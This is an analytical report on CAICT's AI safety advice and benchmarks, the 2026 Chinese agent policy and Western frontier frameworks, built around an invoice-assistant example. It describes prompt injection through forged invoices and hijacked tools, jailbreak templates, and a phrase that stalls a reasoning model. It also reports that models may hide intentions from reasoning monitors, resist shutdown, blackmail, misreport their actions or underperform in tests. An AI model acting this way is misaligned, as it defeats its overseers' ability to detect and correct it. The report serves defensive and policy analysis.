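The grid shows who can act. For example, a hospital that buys a model can do little about the top row except ask its supplier for evidence.

At the development stage, CAICT advises companies to reject illegal or unethical data sources, clean the remaining data and check the work of the people who label it. To remove duplicates, outliers and wrongly formatted records, it recommends a technique from the Harbin Institute of Technology. This example doesn't fit, because the title of the cited paper is about image denoising, which means removing visual noise from pictures. That wouldn't help a developer find a false claim about a medicine in web pages.

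CAICT lists three methods of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation uses a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, and trains the model to make the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. In group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so training encourages the answer that scored 6 and discourages the one that scored 2. This method depends on good scoring. If the second model gives higher scores to answers that sound cautious, the model being trained will learn to write that way.

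Developers then test the result for the two kinds of hallucination CAICT distinguishes. Testers find factual errors by comparing answers with reliable outside sources, and errors of faithfulness by comparing answers with the user's request, the material supplied and the earlier conversation. The second kind matters more for the invoice assistant, because outside sources don't list the correct amount for an invoice. Testers can catch an incorrect payment of €125,000 by comparing it with the document the assistant has just read.

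For the deployment stage, CAICT mostly advises ordinary computer security measures, such as installing updates, switching off unneeded services, encrypting data and requiring more than a password to log in. Its examples include a Tencent tool that can examine 30 AI software components. They also include an audit in which the speech technology company iFlytek checked its training platform, model services and administration pages for unauthorised access and other flaws.

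Some of the most useful rules for agents come from advice on plug-ins that Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and their partners published in 2024. A plug-in should have only the functions, permissions and data it needs. Under this rule, the invoice assistant's mail tool would be able to read messages but not send or delete them. The company should also log the plug-in's inputs, record unusual calls, and keep an up-to-date list of its outside components, so that it can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the plug-in.

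Once a system is in use, CAICT wants each person to see only the information they need. It describes its own question-answering system, which draws only on documents the user has permission to read. Generated content should carry a visible label and a hidden watermark. A special tool can read the watermark to identify the model's version and who used it. Companies should also monitor their systems to catch faults and attacks early.

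CAICT also suggests that companies monitor emotional dependence by measuring how long people use a chatbot and how emotionally involved they are, then adjust the chatbot's behaviour. This might help some lonely users, but it requires the company to analyse very private conversations, a drawback CAICT doesn't mention there.

### Permissions and human confirmation

Four of the measures are specific to agents or especially important for them: permission guardrails, human confirmation, identity checks and tests for deception.

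Permission guardrails are the third of CAICT's three layers, after the keyword filter and the check on meaning. The idea is sound, but two of CAICT's examples don't fit their layers. CAICT puts Microsoft's Prompt Shields in the keyword layer, although it is supposed to detect hidden instructions, which can consist of ordinary words. For the second layer, CAICT cites a method from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that trains a model to judge a user's intention before it answers, which changes the model itself rather than adding an outside check.

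CAICT writes that ChatGPT Agent "forces" users to confirm key actions, and describes this together with Watch Mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats them as separate safeguards. Watch Mode works automatically, but confirmation depends on the model, which OpenAI trained to ask before it buys something or sends an e-mail. It might not ask if it misunderstands its task or follows an attacker's instruction.

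In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 100% of those involving financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. These are good results, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and a perfect score on a limited set of tests doesn't guarantee that the agent will always ask when it should.

The agent also isn't supposed to make transfers between financial accounts, even with confirmation. It refused such high-stakes financial tasks in 89% of tests, compared with 98% for an earlier OpenAI agent based on o3. So CAICT's main example of a safe agent comes from a company that chose not to have its agent do a task very close to the invoice assistant's job.

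Hidden instructions also remain a problem. In tests based on attacks that OpenAI's testers had found, the model ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time, but when an attack required it to fetch private data and pass it on, it resisted only 67% of the time. These figures are for the model without OpenAI's additional filters, so the complete product should do better. They are still a strong reason to put the final check where the model can't skip it. For example, a bank could refuse any payment that lacks a code from the accountant's phone.

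CAICT's advice has since become more specific. AIIA (2026) published a guide to deploying OpenClaw and similar agents, and CAICT is the first of the eight organisations listed as its main authors. The guide requires human confirmation for moving money, sending out sensitive data, and changing or deleting important files and key settings. Under the guide, providers should also switch off high-risk tools by default. People with different levels of trust shouldn't share the same running copy of an agent, because one might gain access to tools meant for another.

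The guide also fills some of the gaps in the 2025 Governance Report. It explains how hidden instructions in text can make an agent exceed its permissions, and warns that an attacker who takes over one agent may use it to reach others. For the second danger, it tells providers to set a security policy for groups of agents but doesn't say what the policy should contain. In June 2026 CAICT and 360 also published a report on agents in companies, which covers how to manage an agent from its introduction to its retirement.

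### Identity checks and tests for deception

ChatGPT Agent is a more concrete example of agent identity than those in the 2025 report. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, its entry in the online catalogue AI Agent Index, the agent's requests to websites can carry a digital signature. They can also carry the generic label of a Chrome browser, which is poor proof of identity because any program can copy it. The signature is better proof, but it doesn't show what the customer allowed the agent to do.

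CAICT's advice on testing for deception is the part most closely related to the shutdown and blackmail experiments. CAICT describes deception as behaviour that appears to follow the rules but breaks them in substance. To detect it, CAICT suggests making it harder for the model to distinguish a test from real use, or hiding a chance to misbehave inside an ordinary task. It also suggests using a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

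CAICT is too optimistic when it says that monitoring both can form a closed loop that recognises bad behaviour and blocks it at the root. In the research CAICT cites for this point, OpenAI warned that a model may learn to hide its intentions if developers punish it for expressing bad ones. Monitoring is still worthwhile, but a clean record is weak evidence of good behaviour, especially if the developer has trained the model to produce one.

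Most companies can't run these tests well because they would need access to the model's reasoning, which suppliers often keep private, and specialists to interpret it. A buyer can more realistically ask the developer for test results and limit the damage the model could do if those results are wrong.

### The invoice assistant, step by step

Suppose a medium-sized company wants to introduce the invoice assistant. Following the 2024 procedure, it puts its head of accounts in charge, together with a security engineer and a lawyer. They rate each risk's likelihood and damage from 1 to 3, then multiply the two numbers. They decide that a score of 3 is about acceptable, so they treat 6 or 9 as high priority, 3 or 4 as medium and 1 or 2 as low. The ratings here are illustrative and don't come from CAICT.

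| Risk | Score before | Measures | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice changes a supplier's account number | 3 × 3 = 9 | Pay only accounts on a list the assistant can't edit; phone the supplier before changing the list | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| The assistant misreads an amount | 2 × 3 = 6 | Compare the amount with the order; limit each payment to €5,000 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| An outsider sends commands through an open port | 2 × 3 = 6 | Close the port; require a login; install updates | 1 × 3 = 3 |
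| The assistant sends invoices to a stranger | 2 × 2 = 4 | Remove its ability to send e-mail or visit websites | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| The assistant holds back a genuine invoice | 2 × 1 = 2 | None; the accountant looks through unpaid invoices every week | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The example uses all four of CAICT's responses. The company reduces the first four risks and accepts the last. It also avoids one risk by not letting the assistant pay new suppliers, and it buys fraud insurance to share the remaining risk. If the company is still unsure, it can let the assistant prepare payments, but not send them, for a few months.

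The accountant also confirms every payment, but this protects the company less than it seems. NeuralTrust, a security company, interprets OpenAI's figures to mean that GPT-5.6 resists roughly nine in ten injected instructions when it calls tools. If the assistant does equally well and criminals send ten forged invoices a year, about one a year gets past it. If the accountant catches four out of five of those, the company loses money about once every five years.

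This calculation assumes that the assistant and the accountant fail independently. An invoice that copies the supplier's style well may fool both. If the accountant catches only one in five of the forgeries that get past the assistant, the company will make a wrong payment almost every year. The accountant may also be rushed, with fifty payments to approve before lunch. And if the assistant writes the confirmation message, it may leave out the new account number and write only "Pay the usual supplier €1,250".

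The list of approved accounts is much stronger because it works even if neither of them notices anything. The payment software refuses any payment to an account number that isn't on the list. The score falls to 3 rather than zero because a criminal could still get the list changed, perhaps by bribing an employee or taking over the supplier's telephone line.

The 2025 framework helps the company divide up the work. The supplier handles development, so the company asks it how the model performs on invoices with hidden instructions and on tests of faithfulness. For deployment, CAICT recommends running systems for sensitive fields such as finance on one's own machines, which keeps the invoices away from outside providers. But the company then has to secure those machines itself, and the open port in Ollama shows how easily that can go wrong. A small company without a security engineer may be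 safer with a good outside service.

During use, the company logs every tool call and regularly checks whether the assistant still needs all its permissions. It also repeats the assessment when the supplier replaces the model, because a new version may read invoices differently. Watermarks are of little use here because the assistant's main output is a payment.

### Which advice could an auditor check?

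Some of these measures are precise enough for an outsider to check within a day. Others depend on numbers that CAICT and AIIA leave to the company:

| Measure | What an auditor could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Close unneeded ports and require logins | Scan the system and try to connect | Little |
| Human confirmation for moving money (AIIA) | Attempt a test payment without approval | A rule for what the person must see |
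| Review permissions every month or quarter (AIIA) | Look at the dated records | Little |
| Keep key logs for at least six months (AIIA) | Open the oldest log | Little |
| Red-team tests | Confirm that a test took place | The number of attacks and a pass mark |
| Hallucination tests | Repeat the test | The highest acceptable error rate |
| Alerts for unusual behaviour | Trigger an alert | The level at which an alert should go off |
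| Tests for deception | Read the results | A pass mark and a consequence for failing |

The 2026 guide gives the most precise requirements. AIIA even tells companies to test old access keys after they retire an agent, to make sure the keys no longer work. Companies could easily forget this simple check. The guide ends with a checklist that separates the duties of the company using the agent from those of its provider; the 2025 Governance Report has no such checklist.

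CAICT could have required each company to write down its own limit for each measure before testing. Otherwise a company can run the test first and then decide that the result was acceptable. Fixed limits from CAICT wouldn't suit every measure, because it can't know how much loss a particular company can tolerate. An error rate of 1% may also be fine for marketing copy and terrible for drug doses.

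Some of the advice also rests on vendors' claims about their own products. CAICT reports that a tool from Ant Group's technology business detects face-swapping with more than 98% accuracy, but doesn't say how often it mistakes a real face for a fake. Suppose a bank checks 10,000 faces, one of them is fake, and the tool misjudges 2% of real faces and 2% of fakes. It will probably catch the fake, but it will also raise about 200 false alarms. CAICT gives no results for Scalekit's identity checks or for Knostic, a tool that controls what users can get out of a company's AI, and only describes what they are supposed to do.

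OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Agent also come from the vendor, but they are more useful because OpenAI describes what each test measured and publishes unfavorable results. For example, ChatGPT Agent did worse than the older agent at refusing transfers. A company could design a similar test for its own assistant.

CAICT's advice is weakest on when to stop. In 2025, it told developers to decide in advance which risks they will accept. Its only clear example of a limit was the medium-risk limit in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but by then OpenAI had replaced that limit with a more flexible rule and released ChatGPT Agent despite its "high" rating in biology and chemistry.

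For agents already in use, AIIA also advises companies to appoint a security administrator and write down the steps for stopping the agent, disabling its access keys and isolating the machines it runs on. But each company has to decide for itself when the administrator should act. For the invoice assistant, one attempt to pay an account that isn't on the list would be a reasonable trigger. The payment software has already blocked the money, so stopping the assistant only delays a few payments while someone finds out where the account number came from.

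## How does CAICT test models, and have companies adopted its advice?

A company that asks its supplier for safety results may get some from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark. CAICT has maintained this test more consistently than the makers of similar Chinese tests have maintained theirs. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Jeffrey Ding checked on three of these tests in the summer of 2025. SuperCLUE had last added models to its safety test in January 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had last updated the page for their test, Flames, in December 2023. CAICT was publishing new results every quarter.

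CAICT's results are fairly informative about how models respond to harmful requests but much less so about what agents do, because most of the published tests end once the model has answered.

### What the benchmark covers

The benchmark originally covered three areas, which CAICT divides into more than 30 types of problem: "bottom lines and red lines", data security and social ethics. The first tests, in April 2024, included topics that Ding translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". By January 2026, CAICT had more than a million test items.

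In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark as version 2.0, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The text of the 2025 Governance Report lists these but does not define them. "Content" presumably refers to harmful output, "protection" to resistance to attacks, and "frontier" to the risks of very capable models, but the difference between "application" and "scenario" is harder to guess. CAICT's industry survey from the same month still describes the benchmark by its three original areas.

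### How CAICT builds and scores a test item

The simplest test item is a question that the model should refuse or answer correctly. Testers make it harder by putting the question inside an attack prompt. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to read a colleague's private messages, but give the explanation when asked to write it into a scene in a play. CAICT counts more than 20 attack methods in the Governance Report and more than 80 attack templates in the industry survey. The counts probably differ because one method can have several templates.

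Testers could produce a million items by applying 80 templates to 12,500 questions. CAICT doesn't say how many of its items are variants of this kind, so the total is a poor measure of the benchmark's breadth.

CAICT explains more clearly how it built its code-security set. It takes code from real open-source projects, uses it to generate risky samples, and then adds prompt attacks to create malicious instructions. The set's more than 15,000 items cover nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods. If CAICT spread the items evenly, there would be about nine for each combination, which is enough to find a general weakness but too few to conclude much about one attack on one function in one language. Using real code is a strength, because developers will ask a model to work on similar material.

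The published results show roughly how the scoring works. Testers record whether the model refused. If it didn't, they check whether the harmful code works, and whether it works without changes. CAICT also rates a model's overall risk in a particular use as controllable, low, medium or high, based on its hallucinations and the harm it could do. Neither January 2026 report gives the scores that separate these levels.

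China Mobile explains its scoring better in slides it presented to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) about its own agent security benchmark. The score for each measure is the percentage of test cases that the agent passes. China Mobile averages these scores within each of four areas, then combines the averages using fixed weights. In a preliminary test, OpenClaw scored 9.09 out of 100. The slides list the four weights, so outsiders can see that they add up to 102%, which is presumably a mistake.

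### What a 10% error rate could mean for an agent

CAICT's best-known result is that language models hallucinated in more than 10% of their output and multimodal models in more than 30%. According to ChinAI, the fifteen models in the published comparison differed widely, so 10% is a minimum and some models did much worse.

If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, nine of its ten answers are still usable. For an invoice assistant that has to get ten steps right, the arithmetic is the same as for a ten-token answer: if each step fails independently 10% of the time, only about 35% of runs are free of error. The table also shows what happens if a check after each step catches and corrects half of the errors:

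| Chance of error at each step | Error-free runs of ten steps, no checks | Error-free runs if checks catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 30% | 3% | 20% |

These figures are only an illustration, because CAICT's benchmark scores answers rather than the individual steps of a task. Opening a mailbox is easier than answering a difficult factual question, so the error rate for many steps should be lower. Errors also tend to cluster. If one invoice in ten has a confusing layout and the assistant makes mistakes only on those, 90% of its runs will be error-free. A company needs to test complete runs of the actual job to learn how often its own agent makes mistakes.

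### The coding models

CAICT's most detailed safety results are for 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November, in a separate report on AI safety. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises the results for three kinds of task. The examples here are illustrative:

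| Task | Possible example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | Write a program that steals passwords | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Code to code | Rewrite a harmless program so that it deletes files | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | Explain what a program does | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less scope for misuse |

In the first kind of task, 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.

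Repeated attempts help an attacker who wants malware, because only one answer has to work. This differs from an agent's job, which may fail because of a single bad step. If each attempt has a 32.7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 70%.

An attacker with working attack code still has to find a target and get past its defences. Concordia AI also describes PACEbench, a test by Shanghai AI Lab and others that comes closer to real conditions. Seven leading models managed some attacks on a single flaw but did much worse on networks with several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web firewall. However, the test used models from 2025, and such results go out of date quickly.

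CAICT warns that coding models could make large attacks possible without human involvement. Its tests partly support this warning, since they show that the models will often write the code for an attack. They don't show whether a model could plan and carry out the rest of the attack by itself.

### Did the benchmark become narrower?

Ding praised CAICT's regular updates in 2025 but thought their scope was shrinking. The first tests covered a wide range of topics. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection. The next update, published in May 2025, covered only hallucination. Ding repeated the criticism when he covered the slides of the 2025 Governance Report.

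Ding later withdrew this claim in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, writing that he was wrong because he had missed the tests of coding models. His correction is convincing, since those tests are more detailed than anything he had described before. But they cover a different subject and don't follow up the early questions on power-seeking.

Ding also describes a few other results from the November 2025 report. CAICT and Ant Group tested the largest version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning, which a filter that checks only the final answer would miss. CAICT also reports that attacks increased the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model, which it doesn't name, by 200%. This means the rate tripled, but Ding doesn't give the starting rate, and a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less worrying than one from 20%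 to 60%.

Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, which makes them less useful to buyers. A company choosing between two coding models usually can't tell whether CAICT rated either of them high-risk. Anonymity isn't unusual in early tests. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also withholds names in a trial version for Simplified Chinese, explaining that the benchmark is still under development. That reason is weaker for CAICT, which has been publishing results since 2024. But companies might stop taking part if a bad result could embarrass them.

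### What about agents and frontier risks?

CAICT's published test results for agents come from the Fangsheng benchmark, which measures ability, not safety. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Benchmark has a frontier dimension, but neither of the January 2026 reports includes results for it. Other researchers ran the shutdown and blackmail experiments described in those reports.

One reason may be how CAICT sets priorities. According to Concordia AI, CAICT ranks risks in the November report by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over very advanced AI gets medium to low priority because it would be extremely severe but seems unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

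This ranking is reasonable for a company's security budget but less so for a national test programme, because tests take time to develop and CAICT would want them ready before the risk becomes likely. The report's evidence on frontier risks is also uneven. For example, it treats agents talking to each other in a non-human language as a sign of developing self-awareness, but ordinary software routinely exchanges data in formats people can't read.

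The report also includes a finding by researchers at Peking University that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree, or even random characters, could make R1 reason without stopping. An attacker could put such a phrase in an invoice, and an agent processing it might then stop working and run up a large computing bill. A time limit would contain the damage, and testers could easily check that the limit works.

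CAICT knows that its methods need to change. In the industry survey, it writes that tests of large models still mostly work like exams, and that research on testing them in changing environments has only just begun. It also says that some developers cheat on rankings, that models used as judges are biased, and that many tests are far from actual use. These comments are about tests of ability, but the same problems affect safety tests. Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder but also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

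The plans for 2026 are broader. CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Ding lists several tests that are relevant here:

- a new round on the security of coding models
- the safety and security of AI smartphones, which could cover some of the problems of agents that work in other companies' apps
- security automation by agents
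- a measure of how autonomously AI writes code.

The third test seems to measure how well an agent protects other systems, since CAICT lists it under the use of AI for security work. It probably doesn't fill the gap in CAICT's testing of agent safety. China Mobile's benchmark is closer to what CAICT needs. It includes tests of whether an agent drifts from its goal, whether it takes part in malicious collusion and whether a person can override it.

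Certificates may also give buyers a one-sided picture. Companies choose whether to register, and those that do well can advertise their certificates. If CAICT keeps the results anonymous, buyers won't learn which companies did badly, because those companies have no reason to mention the test.

### The company commitments

Companies can also show that they take CAICT's advice seriously by signing AIIA's six safety commitments of December 2024. The commitments cover risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research on frontier safety. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the commitments largely mirror promises made by companies elsewhere.

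In July 2025, 18 companies published what they had done to meet the commitments. They described 43 practices, including red-team methods, emergency plans and how they organise safety teams. CAICT doesn't say whether the other four signatories declined to take part or signed later.

The 43 practices are rather few, an average of 2.4 per company. There would have been 108 if each company had described one for each commitment. If each practice belongs to only one commitment, a typical company gave no example for more than half of its commitments. However, CAICT calls the practices "typical", so it may have selected them from a longer list, and a company may do more than it publishes.

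The disclosures show that a company was willing to describe a practice in public. That has some value, because customers, journalists and former employees can point out if the description is false. But a description of a red team doesn't show that the team tested every model, or that anyone delayed a release because of what it found.

Nobody seems to have checked the disclosures independently. CAICT writes in the Governance Report that the industry could in future use tests and sandboxes, and work with third parties, to make sure that disclosures are true and the measures work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of similar promises by American companies, recommends that disclosures explain how companies meet their commitments and that outsiders be able to verify them. AIIA's disclosures partly meet the first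 recommendation but don't yet meet the second.

A check could be simple. If a company says it red-teams every major release, an inspector could pick one release at random and ask for the dated test report, the list of problems and proof that someone fixed them. To check an emergency plan, the inspector could ask the company to stop a test agent and measure how long it takes.

CAICT would be an obvious inspector because it already tests models and has set up a database where security companies and independent researchers can report AI flaws. But it isn't fully independent, since its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also secretary-general of AIIA. It also needs the companies' cooperation for its tests and reports, so it may hesitate to accuse one of them of breaking a promise.

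Yu presented a second document, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reports that CAICT led the work and released the framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions. The framework adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the 2024 commitments, which already included research on frontier safety.

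The framework is weaker evidence of adoption than the 2024 commitments, because its announcement names research institutions as presenters and lists no companies as signatories. CAICT says it will work with the existing signatories of the commitments to put the framework into practice through disclosures and tests.

### Have companies changed what they do?

Some companies do what CAICT recommends. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI security risks, and Ant Group has built a guardrail for its assistant Zhixiaobao that checks the user's intent, mood and topic. But the Governance Report cites both as examples, so the companies had taken these steps before it came out. The examples don't show whether CAICT learned from the companies or they learned from its earlier work.

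CAICT also gives reasons to doubt that a signed commitment changes much by itself. It writes that AI safety at large companies usually belongs to one department, which struggles to coordinate developers, IT staff and lawyers. A head office can therefore sign a commitment that many of its product teams have not read.

Adoption can be slow even when the government has issued rules, as with the labelling of AI content. CAICT writes that a lot of AI content on short-video platforms still has no label, partly because detection is inaccurate and needs too much computing power. Companies are unlikely to follow voluntary advice more carefully than such rules, unless the advice costs little to follow or their customers insist on it.

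### The government's 2026 opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the government published its own policy on agents, formally called "implementation opinions". Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists the issuing bodies as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT. The policy defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act by themselves, according to the translation in Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics.

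The opinions both promote and regulate agents. policycn's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarises a report by the business magazine Caixin, says the opinions list 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to health care. They are meant to help China reach a target of over 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

Much of the safety content resembles the advice from CAICT and AIIA:

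| Subject | CAICT and AIIA | The 2026 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Grant only what the agent needs and review it regularly | An agent must not go beyond what the user authorised |
| Human decisions | Require confirmation for key actions | Users have a right to know and the final say |
| Unusual behaviour | Set up alerts and write down how to stop the agent | Develop tools to detect, block and recover from violations |
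| Identity | Verify who operates a model or agent | Explore a registration platform for agents |
| Emotional dependence | Monitor how long and how intensely people use a chatbot | Protect minors and elderly people |

The opinions also sort decisions into three tiers: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. For the invoice assistant, adding a new supplier could be in the first tier, paying a known supplier in the second, and sorting the mail in the third. This is easier to apply than the four levels in CAICT's financial scheme because it classifies individual decisions instead of whole systems.

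But the rule about authorisation doesn't settle the case of the forged invoice. The accountant authorised the assistant to pay the day's invoices, and the forged one was among them. The assistant's provider could argue that it stayed within its authorisation, while the accountant could reply that she never authorised a payment to a criminal. The tiers would help only if the company had allowed only a person to change bank details.

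The opinions should carry more weight than CAICT's reports because three government bodies issued them. They support mandatory standards in fields such as health care, transport, media and public security. For much of the rest, they rely on industry self-regulation, as CAICT does, but they add ratings of companies' trustworthiness and penalties for deception or hiding defects. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at the firm Shihui Partners, says the opinions are aimed at government bodies, state-owned enterprises and large platforms. He expects that narrow laws on typical risks will be possible later.

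No published account of the document's origin credits CAICT, though CAICT may have influenced it, since MIIT is one of its three authors and could easily have asked its own research institute for help. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official traces the document to the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 and names the risks as leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour. CAICT begins the foreword to its Governance Report with the same "AI+" policy, so the two documents may be similar because they have a common source. Some of the shared advice, such as limiting permissions, is also much older than either document.

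A government standard based on CAICT's test method would be much stronger evidence of influence. CAICT's industry survey lists a standard for large-model safety benchmarks among the priorities of MIIT's standards committee. In January 2026 the benchmark standard was still a proposed project, while the standard for managing AI risks already had an official project number.

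## How does CAICT's emphasis differ from Western frontier-safety work on agents?

Some Western groups publish security guidance for organisations that use agents. It resembles the advice from CAICT and AIIA, including the advice to limit what an agent may do. Others work on frontier safety and study whether the most capable models could cause severe harm or escape human direction. CAICT appears much less concerned with these extreme risks.

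### Security guidance for organisations that use agents

The closest counterpart to CAICT's advice is guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

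The agencies also describe a timing mistake that CAICT leaves out. Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. If a company withdraws the invoice assistant's payment permission at noon, an assistant that started at nine could go on paying invoices all afternoon. Checking permissions before every tool call solves this, and an auditor could test for that check in a few minutes.

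The agencies are much stricter than CAICT about which tasks to give agents. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive task before automating it. An organisation that followed this advice wouldn't let the invoice assistant pay anyone. CAICT could hardly give banks and hospitals the same advice while the Chinese government is pushing for wide adoption of agents.

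The agencies also cover groups of agents, which neither of CAICT's January 2026 reports does. They give an example of a failure that no single flaw explains. Planning agents keep passing an unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of resources. One agent invents a result, the next accepts it as true, and another picks a malicious tool that spreads false instructions to the rest.

Some of the agencies' examples don't require an attacker. An agent told to keep a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during tests or misreport their actions to avoid being shut down. Government cyber agencies are warning ordinary organisations about the kind of behaviour that the shutdown experiments found, so the two Western literatures overlap.

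The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists prompt injection first among attacks, while CAICT's Governance Report barely explains it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum to work together on the safety of advanced models. The forum's paper describes a proposal from some practitioners that no agent should combine the abilities to read private data, read material from strangers and send information out.

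The invoice assistant needs the first two abilities, since it searches the company's mail and opens invoices from outside. It therefore must not be able to send anything out. Removing its access to outgoing e-mail and the web closes most of the routes, but a hijacked assistant could still copy a password into the reference line of a bank transfer. The list of approved accounts limits the damage, because only a known supplier would see the password.

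The forum also describes CaMeL, a design that deals with injection outside the model. CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted language, and a separate interpreter runs it and tracks where each piece of data came from. For the invoice assistant, the company could set a rule that the payee's account number must come from its approved list. If the number came from an e-mail, however convincing, the interpreter would block the payment. The rule wouldn't catch a wrong amount, though, because the amount has to come from the invoice.

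This is more useful to an engineer than CAICT's general advice on guardrails, because it separates checks that always apply from filters that only make an attack less likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum also admits that many agent security problems have no standard tests, and that human confirmation can create an illusion of oversight if people approve actions without checking them. Like CAICT, then, the Forum has little evidence of how safe agents are.

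### How frontier developers set thresholds

Frontier-safety work starts by assessing what the model could do in the worst case, before the developer knows who its customers will be. The main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Hong Kong deepfake fraud in CAICT's 2024 Risk Report cost HK$200 million (about US$26 million), far below that threshold. The lawsuits over the teenager's suicide and over biased hiring would also fall outside the definition. OpenAI says that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

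To track a risk closely, OpenAI also requires it to be plausible, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to undo. The harm must be new as well, meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three categories meet these criteria, each with two thresholds:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
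| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by achieving a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

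OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

CAICT's benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a model that refuses more often scores better. OpenAI tests what a model can do. Because an attacker may find a way round the refusals, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best tools available, and treats the result as a lower limit on the model's capability. A weak model that readily explains simple malware could therefore score badly on CAICT's benchmark and still be far below OpenAI's thresholds, while a very capable model that refuses everything could score well and be above them.

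Developers also use outside testers. In its Governance Report, CAICT says that METR, an American research organisation, designs tests for abilities that could lead to severe risks and tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI before release. METR's best-known measure is the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. A longer task usually gives an agent more opportunity to act before anyone checks its work. Britain's AI Security Institute has released its model-testing platform, Inspect, for others to use. CAICT noted in its 2024 Risk Report that the institute treats autonomy and misuse as its core risks.

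OpenAI hasn't set High and Critical thresholds for agents that resist shutdown, undermine safeguards, deliberately underperform in tests or work for a long time without direction. It treats these behaviours as "research categories", which it studies and for which it names possible responses. For instance, if a model hides its abilities in a test, OpenAI may use a cautious estimate of what it could really do. CAICT has no stopping rule for a model that sabotages its shutdown script, and OpenAI has no precise one.

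OpenAI also keeps a lot of discretion. An internal safety group recommends whether to release a model, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI uses outside testers only when it thinks a model needs deeper tests and suitable testers are available. It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to say so publicly, conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

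Other developers have similar systems. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels" and says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. Each company sets its own thresholds, so a model that crosses one company's threshold might not cross another's.

### CAICT's account of the Preparedness Framework

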